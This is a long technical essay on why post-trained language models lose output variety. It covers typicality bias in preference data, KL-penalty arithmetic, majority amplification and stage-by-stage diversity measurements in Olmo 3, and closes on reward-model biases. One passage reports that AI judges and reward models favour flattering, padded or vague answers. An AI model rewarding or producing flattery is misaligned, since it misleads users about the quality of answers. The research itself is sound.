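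An unusual joke can also win on merit, but the bias means it must be better by a larger margin. For C to become as likely as A, its merit must exceed A's by (α + β) × log(0.50/0.20). With the numbers above, that is 0.61, so C would have to be funny enough to win 65% of comparisons judged on merit alone. If α were zero, C would need to win only 52% of them.

Zhang and colleagues compare the effect to lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how predictable a model's choices are. Sampling at temperature T raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so γ = 2 resembles a temperature of 0.5, and γ = 6.7 a temperature of 0.15. But the ordinary temperature setting acts on one token at a time, while γ acts on the whole answer. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call the whole-answer version global temperature and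 note that only this version is sure to keep answers in the same order of probability.

Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers can favor a different answer than lowering the token temperature. Suppose 60% of a model's jokes open with "Why", split evenly between two jokes, and the other 40% are a single joke that opens with "Espresso". Squaring the whole-answer probabilities and renormalizing them raises the espresso joke from 40% to 47%. A token temperature of 0.5 instead sharpens the choice of opening word first, which raises "Why" from 60% to 69%. Each "Why" joke then has about 35% and the espresso joke has 31%, so the espresso joke is no longer the most likely.

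γ preserves the reference model's ranking of tied answers, so it can't by itself explain why a model favors an answer the reference model ranks lower. The US-state example from Zhang and colleagues may be such a case. New York is the most common state name in the sample of pretraining text they used for comparison, yet the model almost always answered California. The example doesn't refute the formula, because the counts probably include mentions of New York City, and how often people mention a state is not the same as how likely it is as an answer to this prompt.

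### Per-token and whole-answer probability

The exponent of 6.7 mixes two units. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the typicality term in their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The KL penalty also covers the whole answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), a study of how developers calculate the penalty, defines it as a sum over all of an answer's tokens.

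An answer's average log-probability is its total divided by its length L. The reward that the HelpSteer regression supports is therefore

merit(x,y) + (α/L) · log π_ref(y|x)

and for answers of the same length the exponent becomes

γ = 1 + α/(βL)

With 200-token answers and β = 0.1, the exponent γ is about 1.03, and the three probabilities change only slightly, to 50.5%, 29.8% and 19.7%. A coffee joke is about 20 tokens long, which raises γ to about 1.29 and gives probabilities of 54.7%, 28.4% and 16.9%. Only a single-token answer would get the full exponent of 6.7. The name of a state is close to that short, but α came from ratings of ordinary chatbot answers, and nobody has shown that it applies to one-word answers.

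This mismatch follows arithmetically from the paper's own definitions, but no published review of the paper appears to have raised it. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) proves the same relation for another KL penalty, which keeps a student model close to its teacher. A weight of β on the summed penalty has the same effect as a weight of βL on the average.

One common training method does put both sides in the same units. Length-normalized DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length before comparing the pair. The reward implied by the trained model is then (β/L) × log(π/π_ref). Setting this equal to the reward above and multiplying through by L/β gives

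log π* = log π_ref + (α/β) · log π_ref + (L/β) · merit + a constant

The constant is the same for answers of equal length. L has disappeared from the typicality term, so γ is again 1 + α/β.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the Allen Institute's assistant, compares several variants of DPO. Only the length-normalized one improved on the starting model overall, and the final recipe used it with β = 5. The exponent is therefore 1 + 0.57/5, or about 1.11. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the same loss and β for all three of its DPO runs.

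Per-token and whole-answer values of β aren't directly comparable. For 200-token answers, a per-token β of 5 corresponds to a whole-answer β of 0.025, which is a weaker penalty than the usual 0.1. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) used 0.1 for most of the methods it compared, but SimPO, which scores answers by their average log-probability, needed 2.5. With 0.1 and three passes over the data, SimPO's performance collapsed.

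| Setup | γ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| β = 0.1, per-token α used as if it were whole-answer | 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| β = 0.1, units matched, 20 tokens | 1.29 | 54.7% | 28.4% | 16.9% |
| β = 0.1, units matched, 200 tokens | 1.03 | 50.5% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
| Length-normalized DPO, β = 5 | 1.11 | 51.9% | 29.4% | 18.7% |

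The lower three rows are far from mode collapse. This matters for the next step in Zhang and colleagues' argument, the justification for verbalized sampling, which assumes that the model has collapsed completely onto its single most likely answer. The measured α doesn't imply complete collapse for answers of ordinary length.

### Why a small exponent can still matter

The three jokes are a special case because their total probabilities are so close. If each were 200 tokens long, A and C would differ by less than 0.005 in average log-probability per token, whereas pairs in the matched HelpSteer data typically differ by about 0.6. A bias toward predictable wording has almost no effect on ratings when the candidates are about equally predictable.

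Suppose a base model answers a prompt in a conventional style half the time and in an unusual style the other half, and that conventional answers average 0.6 more log-probability per token. A typical unusual answer is then far less likely than a typical conventional one, but the two styles are equally common because there are many more unusual answers.

The typicality term gives every conventional answer an extra reward of 0.57 × 0.6, or 0.34. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds in favor of the conventional style by about 31, turning an even split into 97 to 3. The exponent for 200-token answers is only 1.03, but a difference of 0.6 per token adds up to 120 over the whole answer. Multiplying 120 by 0.0285, the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, gives 3.4, the natural logarithm of 31.

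So the bias could nearly eliminate an unusual style while hardly changing the balance among answers within either style. The size of the effect depends on how much the acceptable answers differ in predictability. With a difference of 0.1 per token instead of 0.6, the even split would become 64 to 36. The 0.6 figure comes from rated pairs in one dataset, and the spread among one model's jokes or stories could be quite different.

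Weaker penalties increase the effect of the bias. At a whole-answer β of 0.025, the equivalent of Tülu 3's setting for 200-token answers, the same bias would multiply the odds by nearly 900,000. But a small advantage in merit would cancel the bias at any β. If raters would choose the unusual style 58% of the time on merit alone, the two styles would have equal rewards and stay equally common.

### When the assumptions fail

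All of these calculations assume that the reference model is also the model that measures typicality. When the reference is the SFT model, as it usually is, while the base model still measures typicality, the formula becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · π_base(y|x)^(α/β) · exp( merit/β )

with the same correction for length as before. If SFT has left the model's preferences among answers alone, little changes. If SFT has taught the model a different set of favorite jokes, raters' taste pulls against that training, toward what was common on the web, and the result may be more varied than the SFT model rather than less.

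The ratio α/β is also meaningful only if the reward and the penalty are on matching scales. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale of α, but developers often rescale a reward model's scores before using them. Subtracting an average doesn't affect the ratio, because it changes every answer's reward equally, but dividing the scores by 2 halves α without changing β. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly notes that rescaling rewards separately for each prompt changes their balance with the KL penalty unless β changes too.

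Some training code doesn't apply the intended penalty. Shah and colleagues examined two standard estimates of KL divergence, which developers can either subtract from the reward or add directly to the training loss. Adding the simpler estimate to the loss produces a penalty whose effect on the model averages out to zero, so the β in the settings file only adds noise. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for reasoning models, adds the other estimate to the loss, which doesn't optimize the intended objective either. A value of γ calculated from the stated β would then not match the actual training run.

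Even with correct code, training may stop well short of the optimum. Olmo 3's developers found that performance on a task improved with preference training up to a point and then declined, so they had reason to stop early. A model whose training stops partway has probably undergone only part of the sharpening. DPO can also go too far. Datasets often contain a single judgment per pair, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two answers, even if another rater would have chosen differently.

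Training can also favor common answers on the way to the optimum, even when raters don't prefer them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the odds between two answers change when training only maximizes reward. Each answer gets a push equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose half of a model's attempts are failed jokes with a reward of 0, while jokes A, B and C each have a reward of 1 and make up 25%, 15% and 10% of attempts. All three have an advantage of 0.5, but A gets a push of 0.125 and C gets 0.05, so A becomes more likely relative to C even though their rewards are equal.

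The equation in Sinha and colleagues' paper supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even between equally rewarded answers. The push toward collapse shrinks as the failed jokes disappear, and it is zero if every answer earns the same reward, because no answer is then better than average. Still, in their simulation of a grid with four equally rewarding regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, despite an added bonus for variety. A KL penalty works against this drift and would restore the reference model's ratios at the exact optimum, but a training run may end before reaching it.

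The derivation also assumes that the reward model learns raters' bias accurately. If it learns only half of the bias, γ exceeds 1 by half as much. It may also exaggerate the bias, or learn something that merely tends to accompany typical text, such as a certain layout. Any other error in its scores has the same effect as a difference in merit. A reward model that overrates joke C can make an assistant repeat C, even though joke A is more typical.

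Real differences in merit cause the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues note that merit needs to be only roughly equal, as long as the differences stay within bounds. With matched units, those bounds are extremely tight for jokes A and B at 200 tokens, where typicality contributes a reward difference of about 0.0015, equivalent to raters splitting 50.04 to 49.96. Any larger difference in how funny the jokes are would outweigh typicality. Between the two styles, typicality contributes 0.34, so it could outweigh fairly large differences in merit.

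A low β magnifies any difference in reward. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. Suppose two jokes are equally probable under the reference model, and raters choose one of them 52.5% of the time, for any reason. The reward gap is then 0.1. At β = 0.1, the favored joke becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.01 about 22,000 times as likely. In a more extreme example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the gap is the same but β is 0.001, and the ratio exceeds 10^43. Training can therefore produce a very narrow set of answers even from preference data with no typicality bias.

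## How much of the lost variety comes from preference data?

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when raters don't favor typical text, so repetition in a chat model doesn't by itself show what caused it. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that typicality bias "plays a central role in mode collapse", but in their review of earlier research they make a weaker claim, that the bias worsens collapse from other causes.

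Several other causes are plausible. Training may exaggerate any majority preference among raters, or optimize an objective that is best met by a narrow set of answers. The examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may all sound alike, and the chat format may trigger a habitual answer. Any of these could leave an assistant telling the same coffee joke every time, but they differ in which joke should remain and when the others should disappear.

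### Majority amplification

Ordinary disagreement among raters is enough to produce near-total repetition, as Slocum and colleagues prove for a choice between two answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer joke A to joke B, for any reason at all. Joke A's reward is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), and at the optimum under a KL penalty the trained model's odds are

π(A)/π(B) = ( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) × ( 0.6/0.4 )^(1/β)

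If the reference model tells the two jokes equally often and β is 0.1, a 60–40 split among raters gives odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which is roughly a 98–2 split in the model's answers. A 55–45 split becomes 88–12, and after an 80–20 split the model tells joke B about once in a million times. The model would match the raters' split only at β = 1.

Jiancong Xiao and colleagues called this effect preference collapse in a 2024 paper and also traced it to the KL penalty. But a model trained on reward alone would have no reason to tell joke B at all, so blaming the penalty can be misleading. Slocum and colleagues have a more specific complaint, that a single number, β, sets both how closely the model follows the reference model and how varied its answers remain.

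The formula works the same way whether typicality bias or something else causes a 60–40 split. The formula also avoids the units problem that weakens the typicality argument for long answers, because raters vote on whole answers. A 60–40 split therefore has the same effect on 200-token stories as on 20-token jokes, with no correction for length.

The two explanations predict that different answers will survive. If typicality bias drives the collapse, the surviving answers should be conventional across prompts. Majority amplification alone preserves whichever answer most raters prefer, even if it is unusual. For example, if 60% of raters find a strange joke funnier, the trained model tells that joke almost every time.

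The practical effect of amplification depends on how evenly raters split. Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model would nearly always pick the same one of two synonyms even if raters only slightly preferred it. For a nearly even split, this is true at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the less popular word would still appear fairly often.

Amplifying the majority preference can also be useful, because it corrects minority votes that are mistakes. In HH-RLHF, the public preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that was random error. Amplification does harm when the disagreement is real. In the paper's example, a survey asks for the best way to reduce income inequality, and 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that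 gave the first answer 99% of the time would hide the views of the other 45%.

The two-answer case also simplifies real training. A story prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, and raters compare only a few of them. The reward model has to generalize from those comparisons, so it usually amplifies a majority preference for some feature, such as a happy ending, rather than for a particular story.

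### A narrow target by design

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the training objective itself causes collapse. If the optimum under a KL penalty is narrow, a better training algorithm will only reach it more reliably.

The objective magnifies small differences in reward, and it also keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for answers whose rewards are equal. Suppose a program checks proofs and gives every correct one the same reward. If the reference model writes a standard proof 99 times as often as an unusual but correct one, the optimal model keeps that 99-to-1 ratio, however low β is.

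This explanation doesn't require human raters, and it applies equally to mathematics and code. It doesn't compete directly with typicality bias, because GX-Chen and colleagues explain why training magnifies differences in reward, while Zhang and colleagues propose one source of those differences.

GX-Chen and colleagues found that replacing the usual reverse KL penalty with a forward one doesn't reliably preserve variety in reinforcement learning, because the forward penalty has a different optimum that can also be narrow. Many researchers had expected the change to help because of how the two penalties treat missing answers. The reverse penalty averages over answers from the trained model, so dropping an answer altogether removes its term from the penalty. The forward penalty averages over answers from the reference model, so dropping any of them altogether makes the penalty infinite.

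*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, derives that optimum for a model choosing among several strategies. Strategy i ends up with the share

ν(i) = β · ν_ref(i) / ( λ − R(i) )

Here ν_ref(i) is the strategy's share under the reference model, R(i) is its reward, and λ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. No strategy disappears, but if the best one's reward is higher than every other strategy's by at least Δ, the others together hold at most β(1 − ν_ref(best))/Δ.

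Suppose the best strategy starts with a 10% share and its reward is 1 point higher than the rest, with β at 0.1. Under the forward penalty, the combined share of the other strategies falls from 90% to about 9%. Under the usual penalty, it falls to about 0.04%. The forward penalty is much gentler but still removes most of the variety. Under both penalties, strategies with equal rewards keep their original proportions relative to each other.

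If Sinha and colleagues are right that maximizing expected reward makes collapse inevitable, variety should keep falling wherever developers use reinforcement learning for long enough.

### Narrow examples and chat templates

If one or two other chat models wrote all the SFT examples, the new model will learn the openings, plots and jokes those models use most. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SFT can overfit to its examples and limit diversity.

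They also mention the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer. Training pairs those markers with assistant-style answers thousands of times, so the markers alone may trigger a standard response. Longfei Yun and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, *The Price of Format*, that templates cause diversity collapse. If they are right, the same model's answers should vary more without the markers.

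| Explanation | Answers that should survive | When variety should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Those the base model finds most probable | During preference optimization |
| Majority amplification | Those most raters prefer, typical or not | During preference optimization |
| Narrow target | Those with the highest reward and, among ties, the reference model's favorites | During preference optimization or other reinforcement learning |
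| Narrow SFT examples | Those that resemble the examples | During SFT |
| Chat template | The standard assistant response | Whenever the template is present |

### Variety at each stage of training

Zhang and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 70B from different training stages and found that post-training reduced the variety of its answers. This single series of models can show when variety fell, but it can't isolate the cause because the stages differ in both their methods and their data.

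Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three series that share a base model. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers published the model at every stage:

- The Think line learns to write out its reasoning. Its SFT examples, about 2.3 million of them, came from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct line answers directly. It had about 2.2 million SFT examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
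- The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO. Its six variants went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers collected 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
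|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed more variety than any other stage in both of the lines that used it. DPO then removed over a third of the variety left in Instruct and about a tenth of the little left in Think.

The Instruct line's 38% figure includes a partial recovery. Its SFT began from the Think model that had already lost 62%, and the broader examples restored some of the lost variety. SFT therefore reduced variety with one set of examples and increased it with another. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of sources, though the two sets also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning.

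For Instruct, SFT removed 49% of the base model's variety on short stories, and DPO removed 9%. Across stories, general instructions, questions about contested values and a set of real user requests, SFT removed between 47% and 65%, while DPO removed between 2% and 15%. These results are evidence against the prediction that DPO should reduce variety most on open-ended tasks, where typicality bias would have many ties to break between equally good answers.

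DPO had its largest effects on summaries, mathematics and code reasoning. On two sets of news summaries, it removed about two-thirds or more of the variety that SFT had left. It also raised the share of the Instruct model's summaries that an AI judge preferred to human reference summaries, from 20% to 95% on one set and from 52% to 94% on the other, so much of the lost variety was probably among bad summaries.

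These numbers are hard to reconcile with typicality bias as the main cause of collapse in Olmo 3, but they don't rule it out, because SFT came first and may have removed the variety that typicality bias would otherwise have removed. Teacher models such as GPT-4 had also been through preference training of their own, so a bias in earlier ratings could have reached Olmo 3 through its SFT examples. The 62% and 38% losses would then be partly an indirect effect of preference data.

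RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that skipping SFT and DPO solves the problem, because these models are much less capable as assistants. They answered 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The AI judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's. Little in their training rewarded changing how they write stories, so it is unsurprising that the stories stayed varied.

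Variety sometimes fell where RL-Zero did change. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the variant with general rewards beat the base model in 77% of comparisons but lost half of its variety. Two other variants lost almost as much variety without a similar improvement, so better answers do not fully explain the loss.

Even so, RL-Zero's results are hard to reconcile with Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable. The developers trained the model without a KL penalty, and it kept most of its variety on most tasks. Either collapse takes much longer than these training runs lasted, or it requires conditions that were absent. One such condition may be starting from a model that already favors a single approach. When the Instruct model went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, its variety on grade-school mathematics fell by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's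 variety.

Whether variety rises or falls also depends on how it is measured. During training, the Think model's score for distinct word sequences in its stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The average embedding distance between the stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20 over the same period, so the finished model was using many different words to tell similar stories.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' reasoning format restricts their answers. They inserted an empty block where the reasoning would go, so that the models answered directly, and concluded that variety did not recover on any task. But in their own results, variety rose by 80% or more on all three summary datasets when the finished Think model skipped its reasoning. Quality also dropped sharply, so this was hardly a useful recovery. The test leaves the chat-template explanation open, because removing the reasoning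 is different from removing the markers around a message.

Other studies have placed the main loss at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite Max Peeperkorn and colleagues, who found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories, and Xingyu Dang and colleagues, who attributed lost variety in reasoning to SFT. The Olmo 3 results make this disagreement less surprising, since two series from the same base model differed just as much.

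### Preferences without human raters

Olmo 3 is also a poor test of human taste, because its preference pairs are largely synthetic. The Think line used about 200,000 pairs made by Delta Learning, a method that Scott Geng and colleagues introduced in 2025. It labels a stronger model's answer as preferred and a weaker model's as rejected, without anyone comparing the two. The Instruct line used about 260,000 pairs, including some that a GPT model judged.

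DPO can therefore reduce variety without human ratings of the answers, so a drop in variety at the DPO stage is weaker evidence that human raters are biased. The preference pairs may still favor typical text. A stronger model may write more predictably than a weaker one, and GPT-4 has shown a stronger preference for familiar text than human experts have.

The pairs that a GPT model judged might help explain why DPO reduced Instruct's variety by 23% and Think's by only 4%. Karouzos and colleagues argue instead that Think's answers were already so alike after SFT that the preferred and rejected answers gave DPO little to separate, while Instruct still had unusual answers to suppress. Their comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two model lines differed in both their starting variety and their pairs.

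In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) looked at human and synthetic preferences across ten open models and tested whether a model could imitate a population of people who think differently from one another. In one task, people had matched words such as "chalk" and "obligation" to one of 88 colors, twice per word, so the researchers could separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency. In the other, people judged which of two things was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

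The researchers simulated individuals by raising the temperature or by adding different text to the prompt. No model matched the human range of color associations, and the only models that matched the human range on similarity were a few without preference training. Models trained on either human or AI preferences tended to show smaller differences between simulated individuals than base models or models with only instruction tuning. The Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature.

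This study is better evidence than Olmo 3 that preference training reduces variety beyond what SFT removes, because some of its comparisons were with models that had already had SFT. It also suggests that the effect doesn't depend on human raters. But developers trained these models with different data and methods, so its results don't separate typicality bias from majority amplification. Both kinds of preference data could contain a bias toward familiar text, and training on either could amplify any small majority.

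### How much of the loss is removed errors?

A base model that gives ten different wrong answers to a sum is more varied than an assistant that always gives the right one, but that variety isn't worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all answers and once among only the correct ones. If training merely removed errors, variety among the correct answers would stay the same.

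The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column is the drop in variety among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers, a rough estimate of how much of the loss was real narrowing.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
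| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Removing errors explains nearly all of the lost variety on HumanEval, a minority of it in mathematics and very little on IFEval. Karouzos and colleagues give similar figures in their text for most tasks, but they attribute 38% of the loss on MBPP to real narrowing. The values in their appendix imply that real narrowing accounts for about 62% of that loss and removing errors for 38%.

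The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. Measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two correct answers to the same problem, and the base model solved only 1.6% of HumanEval problems on a single attempt. Its score therefore comes from the few problems that were easy for it, where solutions may look alike anyway. If so, the method underestimates how varied the base model's correct answers could be, and therefore how much they really narrowed.

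The same comparison can isolate the effect of DPO, the preference-training stage. In algebra, DPO reduced variety among the Instruct model's correct answers from 0.110 to 0.067, and accuracy also fell, from 56% to 51%. On grade-school mathematics, however, DPO raised variety among correct answers from 0.098 to 0.137. A bias that always favored the most typical solution would not easily explain both results.

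Sharpening a base model toward its most common answers can also improve accuracy when those answers are correct, but it hurts when they are common mistakes. On grade-school mathematics, the base model answered 56% of problems correctly on one attempt. Taking the most common of its 16 answers raised that to 80%, because the correct answer was often the most common one while the errors were scattered. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 10% to 8.6%.

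A joke has no correct answer, so researchers need a quality threshold other than correctness for creative tasks. Karouzos and colleagues report that when Alexander Shypula and colleagues (2025) adjusted for quality in this way, preference-tuned models came out as more diverse. Suppose a base model writes 16 different jokes, only three of which make sense, and a tuned model writes 16 that all make sense but are versions of only five jokes. The base model's output is more varied overall, but the tuned model produces more distinct jokes that make sense.

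Such a measure shows how many good options a user can get, but not whether the tuned model has kept the base model's good answers. The base model may occasionally write jokes in a style that the tuned model never produces, and a count of good answers would not reveal that the style is missing. If an AI judge decides which jokes are good enough, its own preference for familiar text could also hide some of the loss.

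### Fine-tuning toward human variety

If SFT on narrow examples reduces variety, SFT on varied examples should restore it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* confirms this for survey answers and computer programs. The researchers measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means its answers match twice as often as people's.

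They tested two Gemma and two Qwen models on three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much less varied than those of the people they were imitating. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

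Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human-written programs moved all four models toward the human level, so training can correct too much variety as well as too little.

Small datasets sometimes reduced variety further. The smaller Qwen model started close to human variety on the surveys, but early in fine-tuning its ratio rose as high as 2.2 before recovering. One reason is the error that comes from seeing few examples. Two flips of a fair coin match 50% of the time. A model that has seen only a few flips may estimate the chance of heads as 60% or 40%, and in either case its own flips will match 52% of the time. These opposite errors cancel in the average forecast, but both increase repetition.

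Other errors can push toward too much variety, such as when a model starts out spreading probability too widely. Both kinds of error shrink as the model learns the target. The researchers prove that the two matching rates can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, for example, the rates differ by at most 10 percentage points.

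SFT therefore does not inherently cause collapse, which suggests that the large losses of variety during SFT in Olmo 3 came from the training examples. The result also shows that models can recover from collapse on a task when developers have thousands of varied human answers for it. It does not show that preference data can be fixed the same way, since more ratings would not remove a bias that raters share.

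### Isolating the effect of typicality

A controlled training experiment could measure how much typicality bias contributes to the loss of variety. Researchers would train two copies of one SFT model by preference optimization, with the same prompts, β and number of steps. One copy would learn from ordinary human preference pairs, in which the preferred answer is more often the typical one. The other would learn from pairs balanced for typicality, so that for every pair in which the preferred answer was more typical by some margin, there would be another in which it was less typical by the same margin.

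Balancing the pairs is hard because an unusual answer that won probably had more merit to make up for being unusual. Selecting more of these pairs would therefore also change how strongly merit predicts which answer wins. Researchers would need to score accuracy, clarity and length separately, then match the pairs won by unusual answers with those won by typical ones on all three. They could also write each answer in both common and less common wording, and balance which version appears on the winning side.

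If typicality bias is the main reason preference training narrows answers, the copy trained on balanced pairs should keep much more of its variety than the other copy. If majority amplification matters more, both copies should narrow by similar amounts, but the balanced copy should settle on less conventional answers. A third copy, trained on pairs with randomly chosen winners, would show how much the training procedure narrows a model when the data contain no shared preference.

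Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of the training data to future work, but their results indicate how much variety a change to the preference data could preserve. In the Instruct line, DPO accounts for 23 of the 66 percentage points of lost variety. Even if balanced preference pairs prevented all of DPO's share, about two-thirds of the total loss would remain. In the Think line, DPO removed only 4 points.

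An experiment that starts from an ordinary SFT model would miss any bias the model had already learned from its teachers. To include that bias, researchers could train two teachers, one on ordinary preference pairs and one on balanced pairs, have each write a set of SFT examples, and compare the variety of outputs from students trained on each set.

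## Does a taste for typical text explain how assistants sound?

Many chat models answer in a style that people now recognize immediately. They compliment the question, organize the answer into lists with headings and bold phrases, give both sides of any dispute and offer more help at the end. If raters' taste for typical text produced this style, it should resemble the text that base models learn from, but it mostly doesn't. For example, someone who asks a web forum how to get red wine out of a carpet is likely to get a two-sentence reply suggesting salt.

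A bias toward text to which a base model assigns high probability should favor the plain style of a forum post over the assistant style when the advice is equally good. Even if SFT had taught a model to write lists under headings, that bias would pull it back toward ordinary web prose. The assistant style survives preference training, so raters, or the reward models that replace them, probably score it highly for some other reason.

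### Other reasons to prefer an answer

A rater in a hurry can't check every claim and may judge by what is easy to see. A long answer looks thorough, for example. On the data company Scale AI's public leaderboard, users even preferred answers that took longer to load. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) suggests they may have associated the wait with more careful work. Brevity is also easier to notice than a factual error. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

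Headings and bold type may appeal to raters through processing fluency, because they make an answer easier to take in. A base model's probability doesn't measure that kind of ease. The preference for easy processing that makes people like typical text could therefore also make them like a layout that is rare on the web.

Praise is pleasant to read, and a vague answer is hard to fault because it claims little. A reward model can learn to reward any of these habits as a shortcut, and it may need few examples to do so. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), biased pairs making up less than 1% of the data were enough to create a significant preference for a format.

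### Five features in rewritten answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested such habits by changing one feature of an answer at a time: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, the voting website. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology.

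GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to add the feature, for instance by making it longer and changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, while the researchers judged vagueness, because those questions needed expertise. Four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs. The table shows how often people and reward models chose the version with the added feature, and the results after a correction described below.

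| Added feature | People | Reward models | Change after correction (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | about 90% | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly less than people | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Vagueness | less than reward models | about 61% | −29.8 | −22.7 |

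On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. People strongly preferred structure, usually rejected padding and jargon, and were evenly split on flattery. Three chat models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore make an assistant more flattering.

The result for structure needs some caution because the instruction listed in the paper's appendix for removing structure is actually the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the pairs didn't isolate structure.

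Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. They describe these choices as human, although the Skywork data mix human and AI judgments.

In the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the signs also differ, so people slightly disfavored features that the models favored. The training data explain the models' preference for length less well. The correlation between length and the preferred answer was about the same in the training data as in the human test, where people usually chose the shorter version. The reward models may have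 learned to favor length from something that tends to accompany it.

To correct the reward models, the researchers used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer in training pairs where neither answer had it, so the answer with the feature was always the rejected one. Training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature was enough to change the models' choices substantially, with almost no effect on their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

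The correction brought the models clearly closer to people only on jargon and vagueness. The other three changes in disagreement are within the margin of error, which is wide with about 100 pairs per feature. The method can also move models away from human preferences, as it did with structure. The reward models already favored structure about as much as people did, and the correction trained them to penalize it.

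These findings don't depend on a measure of typicality, but some of them fit the typicality account. People avoided jargon, which is presumably less predictable than plain wording. But their strongest preference in the study was for structure, which the typicality account doesn't obviously predict.

### What voters reward

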